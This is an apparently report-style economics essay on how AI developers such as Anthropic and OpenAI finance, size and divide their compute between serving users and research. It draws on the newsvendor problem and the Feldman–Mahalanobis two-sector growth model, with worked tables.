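| Arrangement | Who first pays for the chips | What the developer owes | Who loses if demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year cloud contract | Cloud company | Minimum payments, even for unused capacity | The developer, then the cloud company if the developer can't pay |
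| Rental with short notice | Cloud company or other owner | Rent until it cancels | Mostly the owner |
| Chip lease | Lenders | Fixed rent, often for five years | The developer, then any guarantor and the lenders |
| Owned data centre | The developer and its lenders | Any loan repayments | The developer, unless it can rent out the chips |

Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs for five years from a company created for the deal. As Epoch AI explains, the company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and repays the debt with Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Broadcom also covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

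Lenders of the other $4.5 billion get no guarantee and are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on $24 billion of the guaranteed debt. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year in interest. The guarantee accounts for only part of that, because the guaranteed lenders also have first claim on the money.

The data centres for Anthropic's buildout have separate loans. Companies set up for five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf bears the risk of construction problems because it has promised to pay whatever it takes to finish the buildings.

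These arrangements are growing. Dina reports that in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund another lease of Broadcom chips to Anthropic, this time for $63 billion, with deliveries from 2027. Guarantees make the loans cheaper but don't remove the risk that demand for AI falls. Broadcom would then have to pay just when its own chip sales were likely to be weak.

SpaceX, for example, owns the data centres it built for its own models and recovers some of the cost by renting capacity to Anthropic. Either company can end the original lease with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion after giving notice, far less than under a five-year lease. However, SpaceX could also give notice, and Anthropic would then lose access to the chips after 90 days.

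Anthropic is taking on more long-term risk through Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres. Partners find the sites and power and run the facilities, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest, Forlini reports. In return, Anthropic depends less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could keep scarce capacity for themselves.

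### How much to buy

A developer's purchase of compute resembles the newsvendor problem in economics, in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a unit of compute costs c, earns revenue p if it serves customers, and is worth s for research if customers don't need it. F is the probability that the developer has already bought enough to cover demand.

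One more unit earns p − c if customers need it and loses c − s if they don't. Its expected profit is

(1 − F) × (p − c) − F × (c − s)

As the developer buys more, F rises and the expected profit from another unit falls. It should stop when that profit reaches zero, which happens when

F = (p − c) ÷ (p − s)

Suppose p is 2, c is 1, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 160 units.

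| Value of an idle unit (s) | Best probability of covering demand (F) | Units to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 126 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 149 |

If idle chips are worth 0.6 to researchers, the developer should buy about a quarter more chips than if idle chips were worth nothing. If they are worth at least as much as they cost, the developer should buy them for research even if it has no customers.

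When idle chips are worth nothing, F equals (p − c) ÷ p, which is the inference gross margin. A developer with a high margin can therefore afford more unsold capacity. Amodei made the same point when he described Anthropic's margins as a buffer between buying too much and too little. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 supports the 85% margin in The Information's headline. (The $9.7 billion Kahn gives for research computing and infrastructure exceeds the total compute bill of $8.9 billion, so it probably includes other costs.) Under the formula, a developer with that margin should buy enough compute to have an 85% chance of covering demand, even if it has no use for idle chips. The last customers to arrive may pay less than the average, which would make the right figure lower.

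Each idle chip a developer moves to research is also worth less than the one before. Amodei told Patel that research has roughly logarithmic returns, so raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% would bring much less per dollar than the first 50%. If a developer applies the first idle chip's value to all of them, the formula will therefore overstate how much compute it should buy.

The formula also assumes that a developer loses a sale whenever it runs out of serving capacity. In practice, the developer can take chips from research or rent more at short notice. Buying a unit in advance then saves only the cost of that substitute, which replaces p in the formula. If short-notice compute costs 1.5 and an idle unit is worth 0.6, the best probability of covering demand falls from 71% to 56%. A developer that can move idle chips to research has reason to buy more in advance, but less reason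 if it can also take chips back from research during a shortage.

The risk of bankruptcy is another reason for caution, because the formula maximizes average profit without accounting for whether the company would survive a bad year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at a December 2025 conference that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of demand so that it can still meet its obligations. In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is 52 units, which bring in 104. A company with no savings could therefore buy at most 104 units and still pay for them in that scenario, compared with the 126 that maximize average profit when s is 0.6. Using idle chips for research doesn't raise this limit, because the research brings in no revenue that year.

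Savings of 22 would let the company buy all 126 units. Investors' money can therefore increase buildout even if the developer never spends it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about twice the $70.7 billion it had contracted to pay over the following 12 months.

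### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth in demand, but not for another full tenfold increase. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace equivalent to about 80-fold growth in a year, as Epoch AI points out. Axios reports that Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, and that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute.

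Anthropic looked for compute that was already running. In May it agreed to the SpaceX lease, whose annual rent can be more than twice Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. By October, a series of deals had given it access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029, according to Forlini. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% across the industry in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

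In the filing quoted by Rijo, Anthropic doesn't say how much more its $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost than the same compute on long-term contracts. If the premium was 30%, long-term contracts would have saved about $1.2 billion, and if it was 50%, $1.7 billion. Either amount is larger than the quarter's $567 million operating loss. Excluding stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%, Nolan reports. The company plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as Anthropic Direct's data centres open.

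Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. About $451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic could spend less than the $895.4 billion total because $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions or comes with rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

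The commitments are very large compared with Anthropic's current business, but not compared with its recent growth. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, they average about $117 billion a year, three times the annualized compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. If spending on compute quadruples over the next year, as it has in recent years, Anthropic will spend roughly $100 billion in the 12 months for which it has committed $70.7 billion, and will have to buy the rest at fairly short notice.

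### OpenAI's earlier and larger purchases

OpenAI bought earlier and on a larger scale than Anthropic. In 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts of compute, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. In a spring 2026 memo to investors, reported by Key Context, OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts and planned to reach 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 at the end of 2027.

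OpenAI argued that compute now limits what a developer can sell, and Anthropic's outages that spring supported that argument. Amodei argued that a company can recover from a compute shortage but not from bankruptcy, and that some competitors hadn't worked out the risks they were taking. He added that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, whose demand he considers steadier than consumers'.

OpenAI's demand forecast was closer to what happened in early 2026. That doesn't prove that its purchases were the better bet, since a cautious buyer will always look wrong in a year when demand is near the top of the expected range. The shortage also did less damage than OpenAI's memo implied. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, and it rented more capacity within months, though at a high price. By May, outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by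 the end of the year, well above OpenAI's estimate for Anthropic.

Since then, Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in September, put Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Two months later, Anthropic's disclosed commitments exceeded $900 billion. These totals may cover different kinds of contracts and different periods, so they don't establish which company has committed more, but they make it hard to describe Anthropic as the more cautious of the two.

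### How fast supply can grow

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Chip production is growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

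Leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold each year, they reach 80% in about three years. Once they hold that much, their compute can't keep growing much faster than total supply, however much they are willing to pay.

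The main bottlenecks in chip output in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a single unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier forecast based on supply-chain limits, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the total would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then.

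Power is another constraint, because data centres need grid connections, permits and electrical equipment that take a long time to arrange. Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers in different power markets so they could build at five sites at once. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that amount every year, which would mean around 300 gigawatts in 2029. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Better chips only partly reduce the need for power. When OpenAI tripled its power capacity, its compute quadrupled. At that rate of improvement, increasing compute 2.5-fold a year would still mean nearly doubling power use every year.

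Capital spending may be the tightest limit on compute supply by the end of the decade. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it already took up most of their operating profits. Since chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year, 70% more spending buys about 2.2 times as much compute as the year before.

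Quadrupling compute purchases each year would require spending to triple annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and nearly $10 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers can't sustain their recent growth for long unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. This is compatible with its finding that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, but financing one company's data centres is much easier than tripling the whole industry's investment every year.

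Serving can grow faster than the supply of chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. A developer whose fleet grew 2.6-fold with the same improvement could serve four times as much agent use with a slightly smaller share of its compute.

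## The Feldman–Mahalanobis two-sector model and how well it fits AI

Economic planners in the Soviet Union and India once faced a choice much like an AI developer's. A country can use its new machines to make consumer goods, which raises living standards soon, or to make more machines, which lets it produce more of everything later. Grigory Feldman, an engineer at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, modeled this choice mathematically in 1928. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently published a very similar model in 1953, which shaped India's Second Five-Year Plan, for 1956 to 1961. According to Bhagwati and Chakravarty's *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar restated Feldman's version in 1957 and improved it considerably.

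India's First Plan had treated saving as the limit on growth, as if any money people saved could become factories. Mahalanobis thought the limit was how many machines the country could make, because a country that can't import machines can install only as many as it produces, however much its people save.

### How the share of new machines sets the growth rate

In the model, the economy has two sectors, one that makes machines and one that makes consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector, but it must stay there once installed. The planner sends a fixed share k of each year's new machines to the machine-making sector and the rest to the consumer sector. There is no foreign trade, workers are plentiful, machines never wear out, and every machine runs at full capacity.

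Let I be the number of machines made in a year, and let b be the number that each machine in the machine-making sector produces per year. That sector receives k × I of the new machines, and each of them makes b more the next year. Output of machines therefore rises by k × b × I, so it grows at a rate of k × b. After t years it is

I(t) = I(0) × (1 + k × b)^t

The consumer sector receives the other (1 − k) × I machines. If each produces c units of consumer goods a year, consumption rises by (1 − k) × c × I. Adding up these increases over t years gives

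added consumption = I(0) × [(1 − k) × c ÷ (k × b)] × [(1 + k × b)^t − 1]

A higher k makes the first bracket smaller and the second one grow faster, so consumption rises more slowly at first and more quickly later. In the long run, consumption and total output both grow at a rate close to k × b.

Growth can't exceed b, even if every new machine goes into making machines. Feldman (1928) noted this ceiling in *National Income and Its Growth* and calculated how the growth rate depends on the ratio of capital in machine-making to capital in consumer goods. With b at 0.485, a ratio of 0.2 allows steady growth of 8.1% a year and a ratio of 0.5 allows 16.2%. A ratio of 2 allows about 32%, two-thirds of the ceiling, and Feldman thought there was little point in raising it further. He recommended first getting more out of existing machines, for example by running factories for several shifts a day,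 and then shifting the economy towards machine-making.

### A worked case

Suppose an economy initially makes 10 machines a year, and b and c are both 0.3. The planner can set k at 0.3, so that machine production grows 9% a year, or at 0.6, so that it grows 18%.

| Year | Machines made, k = 0.3 | Machines made, k = 0.6 | Added consumption, k = 0.3 | Added consumption, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
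| 1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 52.3 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| 12 | 28.1 | 72.9 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| 13 | 30.7 | 86.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| 20 | 56.0 | 273.9 | 107.4 | 176.0 |

People consume more under the low share for the first 12 years. From year 13, they consume more under the high share, which makes up the earlier shortfall by year 16. After 20 years, added consumption is 64% higher under the high share.

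The wait depends partly on how soon a new machine starts producing, which these equations assume takes a year. If machines started producing as soon as they were made, the high share would pull ahead after about 10 years.

Each further increase in k takes longer to raise consumption. A lecture note, *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), plots consumption with k at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 and b at 0.25. Under the annual equations above, consumption with k at 0.7 overtakes consumption with k at 0.2 after about 15 years, while moving from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 26 years to raise consumption.

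The wait is also long if machine-making is unproductive. Mahalanobis, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, put India's actual figures for the Second Plan at 0.11 for b, 0.53 for c and 36% for k. Machine production would then grow only about 4% a year, and India's share of 36% would take about 24 years to produce higher consumption than a share of 18%. Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, gives Mahalanobis's original estimate of b as 0.20, nearly twice what India achieved, though Mahalanobis warned that the government had changed the plan too much for a strict comparison.

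Using the actual figures, Mahalanobis calculated that India's national income should have reached 129.7 billion rupees in 1960–61, and it reached 130.1 billion. Because he took b and c from the results of the same five years, the close match shows that the equations can describe what happened, but not that they could have predicted it.

The share k also differs from the economy's reinvestment rate. Suppose the economy in the table starts with 90 units of consumer goods and 10 machines, so it invests 10% of its output. After 20 years it invests 22% if k is 0.3 and 51% if k is 0.6. When b and c are equal, the reinvestment rate moves towards k, but only as fast as new machines change the mix of factories. Bhagwati and Chakravarty considered this the model's main virtue. A government can't invest half of its output next year if most of its factories make cloth.

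The equations don't determine the best k. Mahalanobis recognised that it depends on how many years ahead the planner looks. It also depends on how much the planner values consumption now compared with later, and on what capital the economy should have when the plan ends. A planner could do better by changing k over time than by keeping it fixed.

### Objections to the model

A country that trades can avoid the limit by selling consumer goods abroad and buying machines. Feldman covered this case in the second part of his article, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth of the Quantities* (1928). With free trade, the country can invest whatever it produces beyond its people's minimum needs, whichever sector produces it. It should export what it makes most efficiently and import the rest. But he thought the Soviet Union had to plan largely as if it were a closed economy, because hostile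 capitalist countries surrounded it.

Mahalanobis had a different reason for building machines at home: India lacked the foreign currency to keep importing them. This reason holds while the shortage lasts, but India was never really closed to trade. At the conference where Mahalanobis presented his figures, another participant argued that the cost of the programme should include the food and fertiliser India might have to import before its own fertiliser plants were ready. Mahalanobis answered that hungry people couldn't wait for a perfect plan. His answer justifies buying the food, but the model should still have included its cost.

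The assumption that machines can't change sector is also too strong. Feldman's example was a rolling mill, which shapes steel and can't be turned into a machine for making cloth. But much of an economy's equipment can serve either sector. Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, pointed out that a railway can carry building materials or flour, and a power station can supply either sector. A planner who redirects the electricity is in effect moving the power station from one sector to the other.

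Weitzman added a third sector, which makes materials that both of the others need, and asked when a planner should divert those materials from consumer goods to machine-making. Doing so leaves some consumer-goods factories idle. It isn't worthwhile if consumer goods use little of the shared materials, because the economy then loses a lot of consumption to free up a small amount of material, or if investment is already close to the level the planner wants. In one of his examples, the economy invests 5% of output, the planner wants 30%, and each unit of consumer goods uses half a unit of shared materials. Even then, the planner should not divert materials and should expand machine-making only by adding new machines. Weitzman concluded that the two-sector model isn't literally true but is probably a good guide for a poor country that wants to industrialise.

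The economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen objected that the model describes only supply. It doesn't explain why people would buy exactly the consumer goods that factories make and save the rest of their income. Katano replied by adding an equation for saving, and found that investment and income followed the same paths as before, because he solved for the saving rate that fits the plan. In the worked case with k at 0.6, the plan is consistent if people save 60% of every additional unit of income. The government would still need taxes, rationing or high prices to make them save that much.

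C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda, two economists in Bombay, made the objection that mattered most in Indian politics. They argued that the machine-making sector can't grow without more wage goods, their term for the food, clothing and other basic products that workers need. In *The Indian and Chinese Growth Experience as Case Studies*, Saurabh (1985) likewise says the model makes a crucial but unstated assumption that the surplus of wage goods is large enough.

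The worked case shows how the shortage could arise. Suppose making each additional machine requires 0.7 units of consumer goods for the extra workers. By year 5, with k at 0.6, the machine-making sector needs 9.0 more units than at the start, but the economy produces only 8.6 more, so everyone else would have to consume less. With k at 0.3, the sector needs only 3.8 of the 12.6 additional units.

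Feldman saw part of this problem and counted the consumer goods needed for additional machine-making workers separately. Mahalanobis proposed expanding small workshops and cottage industries alongside heavy industry, because they could make consumer goods with simple tools and employ people who would otherwise have little work. This helps with cloth and soap but does less for food, and the objection was mainly about food.

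Vakil (1978), in *Draft Sixth Plan*, recalled that when the government's panel of economists met to discuss the Second Plan, the deputy chairman of the Planning Commission took him aside and told him not to pursue the point because the government had already committed itself to the plan. If Vakil's account is accurate, the objection failed for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

It is less clear whether events proved Vakil right. A blog essay, *The Rents of Misdelivery*, summarises a study of why Indian industry later stagnated. The study attributes the stagnation not to a shortage of wage goods but to slower public investment, badly run infrastructure, industrial regulation and slow growth in farm incomes, which limited demand for industrial products. If that is right, farming did hold industry back, but through weak demand from farmers rather than a shortage of food for workers.

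### The analogy with AI

No economist seems to have published a comparison of this model with how AI developers divide their compute, so the mapping is best treated as an untested analogy. The nearest work, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), uses a different two-sector model. It starts from the fact that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter use planned investment through 2027 to infer how large an AI productivity boom investors must expect, but they don't address how a developer should use its chips.

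Answers to users correspond to consumer goods. Machine-making has two counterparts, buying chips and finding better methods, since both expand a developer's capacity. Economists of AI often combine the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Planning model | AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | Answers to outside users | Users' payments help buy more chips |
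| New machines | Chips from the buildout and better methods from research | The developer buys the chips from others, and all its chips can use the methods |
| Share k of new machines | Research share of compute | The developer can change the use of old chips as well as new ones |
| Output per machine, b | Effective compute gained per unit of research | It changes as research gets harder |
| Planner | The company's managers | They need customers and investors to agree |

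The basic conflict is the same in both cases. A developer that moves chips to research serves fewer users now and hopes to serve more users, or serve them better, later. How much of the rest of the model applies to AI depends on the differences in the last column.

### Chips can change use

An AI developer can shift computing capacity between serving users and training in hours, whereas Feldman's planner needed decades to shift capacity between consumer goods and capital goods. DeepSeek, for example, moves machines from serving users to training every night.

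Suppose the machines in the worked case could switch sectors, and the planner wanted to invest 30% of output. Investment could rise from 10 to 30 units immediately, and consumption would fall from 90 to 70. Output and consumption would then grow 9% a year. If machines can't switch, a planner who sets k at 0.3 keeps consumption at 90 or more, but investment takes decades to approach 30% of output. By year 5, consumption is about 108 if machines can switch and 103 if they can't.

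The ability to switch equipment between uses brings the benefits much sooner, but it also means an immediate cut in consumption. Feldman's consumers are protected from such a cut because looms can only make cloth, whereas an AI developer can move chips from serving users to research the same day.

The conflict between present and future use therefore applies to a developer's fleet split, but the slow approach to a higher reinvestment rate and the 12-year wait don't. Mistakes also do less harm than in the planning model, because the developer can move the chips back. The assumption of full capacity fits AI better than it fitted India, since chips that customers don't need can run experiments, while a cloth factory without customers stands idle.

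A developer can generally choose whether its chips serve users or expand capability, except for chips designed only for inference and those that cloud companies use to sell its models. Spending on new capacity comes closest to Feldman's assumption that machines can't be moved to another use once installed, because a developer that has signed a five-year lease or paid for a data centre can't easily recover the money it has committed.

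### Customers help pay for expansion

In the planning model, making consumer goods adds nothing to the supply of machines, so a higher k always means faster growth in the long run. An AI developer that serves fewer users, however, has less revenue to spend on chips, so serving users is partly a way of expanding. Exports play a similar role in Feldman's trading economy, where they pay for machines from abroad.

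The invented developer from earlier shows how this can reverse the result. It has 100 units of compute, earns $375 million a year from each serving unit, and pays $300 million for each new unit. Suppose that every 10 percentage points of research share raise its software's efficiency by 5% over the year. The table compares research shares of 60% and 80%, first when the developer spends a fifth of its revenue on chips, and then when it spends all its revenue on chips because investors cover its other costs. The table ignores chip retirements.

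| Revenue spent on chips | Research share | Fleet | Software efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 1.10× | 1.30× | 1.43× |
| 20% | 80% | 1.05× | 1.40× | 1.47× |
| 100% | 60% | 1.50× | 1.30× | 1.95× |
| 100% | 80% | 1.25× | 1.40× | 1.75× |

The higher research share gives slightly faster growth when little of the revenue goes into chips, as in the planning model, but slows growth when all of the revenue does. The rule that reinvesting more in machine-making speeds growth therefore holds for research only if research adds more capacity than the lost revenue would have bought. In reality, research also affects what customers will pay, so a developer can't measure the two effects separately.

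Tsuru's and Sen's objections also apply more strongly to AI than they did to India. A planner could ration consumer goods and pay for machines with taxes, but an AI developer needs enough customers willing to pay a profitable price for its models' answers, and nothing guarantees that they exist.

Vakil and Brahmananda's critique also applies to AI, with money in place of food. A developer that puts too much compute into research can run out of money to pay for it, just as a country that puts too many people to work on machines can run out of food. The earlier rule that revenue exceeds the compute bill only when the research share is below the gross margin is a version of the wage-goods limit.

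A developer can relax its limit with investors' money, much as a country can with foreign aid. Bhagwati and Chakravarty describe how a country can come to need less aid if it grows at a constant rate and saves a larger fraction of each additional unit of income than it saves on average. The gap between its investment and its saving then shrinks every year until it closes. A developer's gap would close in the same way if it kept a larger fraction of each additional dollar of revenue than it keeps on average, and if its investment didn't speed up. That last condition didn't hold in 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were raising their commitments.

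### Research produces knowledge

A machine can work in only one factory at a time, but a developer can use a better training or inference method on all its chips. If research makes the software 20% more efficient, a developer with 40 units of compute for serving and 60 for research can do work that would previously have taken 48 and 72. It doesn't have to decide where to install the improvement, so k has no exact counterpart for software improvements.

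The gain from a discovery also grows with the size of the developer's fleet. A discovery worth 20 units to a developer with 100 is worth 200 to one with 1,000. A large developer can therefore justify research that would make no sense for a small one, even if both devote the same share of their compute to research. In the planning model, by contrast, a machine-making sector of a given size produces the same number of machines however large the rest of the economy is.

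Competitors can copy the discovery too, by reading about it, hiring the people who made it or training on the model's output. Copying makes research more productive for the industry as a whole, because one company's experiments can improve every company's chips. But it reduces the reward for the company that paid for the experiments, because competitors can offer the same improvement and drive down prices. A planner would count all the benefits and so would probably choose a higher research share than a company would.

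Feldman's growth formula also assumes that b stays constant, which is a bigger problem when applying it to AI. In the model, doubling the machines in the machine-making sector doubles its output, whereas doubling the number of experiments doesn't necessarily double research progress. Amodei described the returns to research as roughly logarithmic. Barnett found that the compute needed to develop major pretraining improvements doubled each year, which also suggests diminishing returns. If every improvement followed this trend, a developer would have to double its research compute each year to keep making improvements at the same rate.

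With a constant b, a fixed research share produces steady growth by itself. If b falls as methods improve, the same share produces slowing growth unless something else, such as chip purchases, enlarges the fleet. A higher share still puts the developer ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but it no longer produces the permanently higher growth rate that is the model's most striking prediction.

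### Chips age quickly

Machines in the worked case last forever, but the lecture note on Feldman's model adds depreciation, d, the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Machine production then grows at k × b − d instead of k × b. Suppose machines last about five years, so a fifth of them wear out each year. With b at 0.3, machine production shrinks 11% a year when k is 0.3, and 2% when k is 0.6. The planner would have to send two-thirds of new machines to machine-making to keep the economy the same size.

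Feldman worked out the same limit for machines that become obsolete. If their rate of obsolescence is higher than b, the economy can't replace them at all. He warned that replacing old equipment slows the growth of consumption unless the new equipment is more productive. New AI chips usually are more productive, since a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year.

When a fleet grows very fast, replacing retired units adds little to the buildout. A developer that retires 20 of its 100 units and wants 400 a year later has to add 320, only 7% more than the 300 it would need without retirements. If it wants 120, it has to add 40 instead of 20, twice as many. Replacement will take up a much larger share of the buildout once growth slows.

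Fast ageing also makes it risky to wait a long time for a reward. A planner could accept 12 years of lower consumption because steel mills last for decades. But 12 years is longer than two five-year chip leases, and models lose customers to newer ones within months. A developer still sacrifices first and benefits later, but the benefit has to arrive while its chips and models are competitive.

The payoff from a high share may well arrive in time, because AI grows much faster. In the version of the model without delays, the wait is inversely proportional to b. With b at 3 instead of 0.3, the high share pulls ahead after about one year instead of 10. Delivery times for compute then become the main obstacle.

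### Developers buy their chips from others

The formula k × b comes from Feldman's model, in which machines make more machines. AI chips don't yet do this. They are made in factories that run on specialised equipment and human labour, and a developer doesn't increase those factories' output by giving its researchers more compute.

A single developer is therefore like a small trading country. It can choose any mix of serving and research and still buy chips, as long as it has the money. The planning model's central claim, that a lack of machine-makers limits investment, then doesn't hold. But the comparison weakens as the buyer grows. Anthropic and OpenAI probably pushed up the price of rented chips in early 2026, just as a large country's purchases can raise world prices.

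The model's claim that the output of capital goods limits investment does hold for the AI industry as a whole. Developers together can't buy more chips than factories make, and memory and packaging plants were the tightest limit in 2025. More money from investors raises prices until someone builds more factories. These factories also fit Feldman's assumption that capital can't move between sectors, since a packaging plant can't be used to serve users directly.

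Much of the spending on AI doesn't go directly into chipmaking capacity. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) projected in the spring that AI investment would rise from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Of the 2026 total, 65% is for chips and the equipment around them, 30% for data centres and 5% for power. None of these categories includes building chip factories. Chipmakers pay for those out of their earnings and decide how much to expand. In the planning model, the industry-wide share k therefore depends more on memory makers, packaging companies and equipment suppliers than on any AI developer.

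Computing power is also growing much faster than it could if the machines only reproduced themselves. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips improve and partly because the industry takes more workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy. Feldman's model assumes a closed economy, which has no outside source of resources. His equations would describe the AI industry better if the industry became too large to keep expanding by drawing on the rest of the economy.

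### If AI ran chip and power production

The model would fit AI much better if AI systems and robots could build chip factories, make chips and run power stations with little human help. Chips would then help produce more chips, and b would measure how much new capacity each unit of the industry's existing capacity could make in a year. k would be the share of new capacity that went to expanding the industry instead of serving people.

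The assumption of plentiful labour would also become more realistic. Feldman made it because the Soviet Union had millions of underemployed peasants. Chip factories today need engineers and technicians who take years to train, but if an AI system could do their work, a developer could run as many copies as it had chips for.

Weitzman's three-sector version would probably fit best. Chips would be like his shared materials, because their owners could move them between answering users, doing research and running a factory. Chip-making equipment would be like Feldman's rolling mill. The industry could reassign its chips immediately but would still have to wait for more factories. Weitzman's result suggests that taking chips from users would be worthwhile only if it released enough of what the factories lacked. If the factories lacked equipment rather than computing, more chips would do little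 to speed them up.

The wage-goods problem would also return, with electricity in place of food and clothing, because an AI-run factory needs power for its robots and the chips that control them. A plan that expanded chip production faster than power production would leave some chips without electricity.

Feldman's ceiling would apply too. To match the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power without drawing on anything from outside, an industry would need a b of at least 1.5, even if all its new capacity went into expansion. Each unit would have to make one and a half more every year, including its share of factories and power stations. If 40% of new capacity served people instead, b would have to be 2.5. Better chip designs could provide part of that increase without more factories. But as long as chip factories take years to build, an industry that depended on its own output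 could grow more slowly than today's, even with no shortage of workers.

Even if an AI-run industry could reproduce itself, that wouldn't determine what its growth is for. Feldman wrote that a socialist economy should produce machines for their own sake only temporarily, so that consumption could later grow faster. Private owners of an AI-run industry would have a similar reason to eventually stop if they depended on selling to people. If they could keep expanding without customers, demand would no longer limit them as it now limits AI developers, and they alone would choose k.

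## The best split over time for one developer

The planner in the Feldman–Mahalanobis model keeps the share k fixed for decades. An AI developer can change its research share at any time, so it also has to decide when to do its research. In the simplest version of this problem, two plans with the same average research share can leave the developer with very different amounts of compute.

### A four-year plan

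Suppose a developer has no outside money and wants as much compute as possible four years from now. As before, serving users pays for more chips, and research lets each serving chip earn more later.

Let K be the developer's compute and u its research share. Let v be the yearly rate at which compute would grow if every chip served users. Research raises v, and serving raises K:

v′ = θ × u × v

K′ ÷ K = (1 − u) × v

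The prime marks a yearly rate of change, and θ measures how productive research is. Suppose v starts at 0.5, so full-time serving would finance growth of 50% a year, compounded continuously. If θ is also 0.5, full-time research would raise v at a rate of 50% a year. The end date T is four years away.

| Plan | Average research share | v at the end | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for two years, then serve for two | 50% | 1.36 | 15-fold |
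| Serve throughout | 0% | 0.50 | 7.4-fold |
| Split the chips evenly throughout | 50% | 1.36 | 5.6-fold |
| Serve for two years, then research for two | 50% | 1.36 | 2.7-fold |

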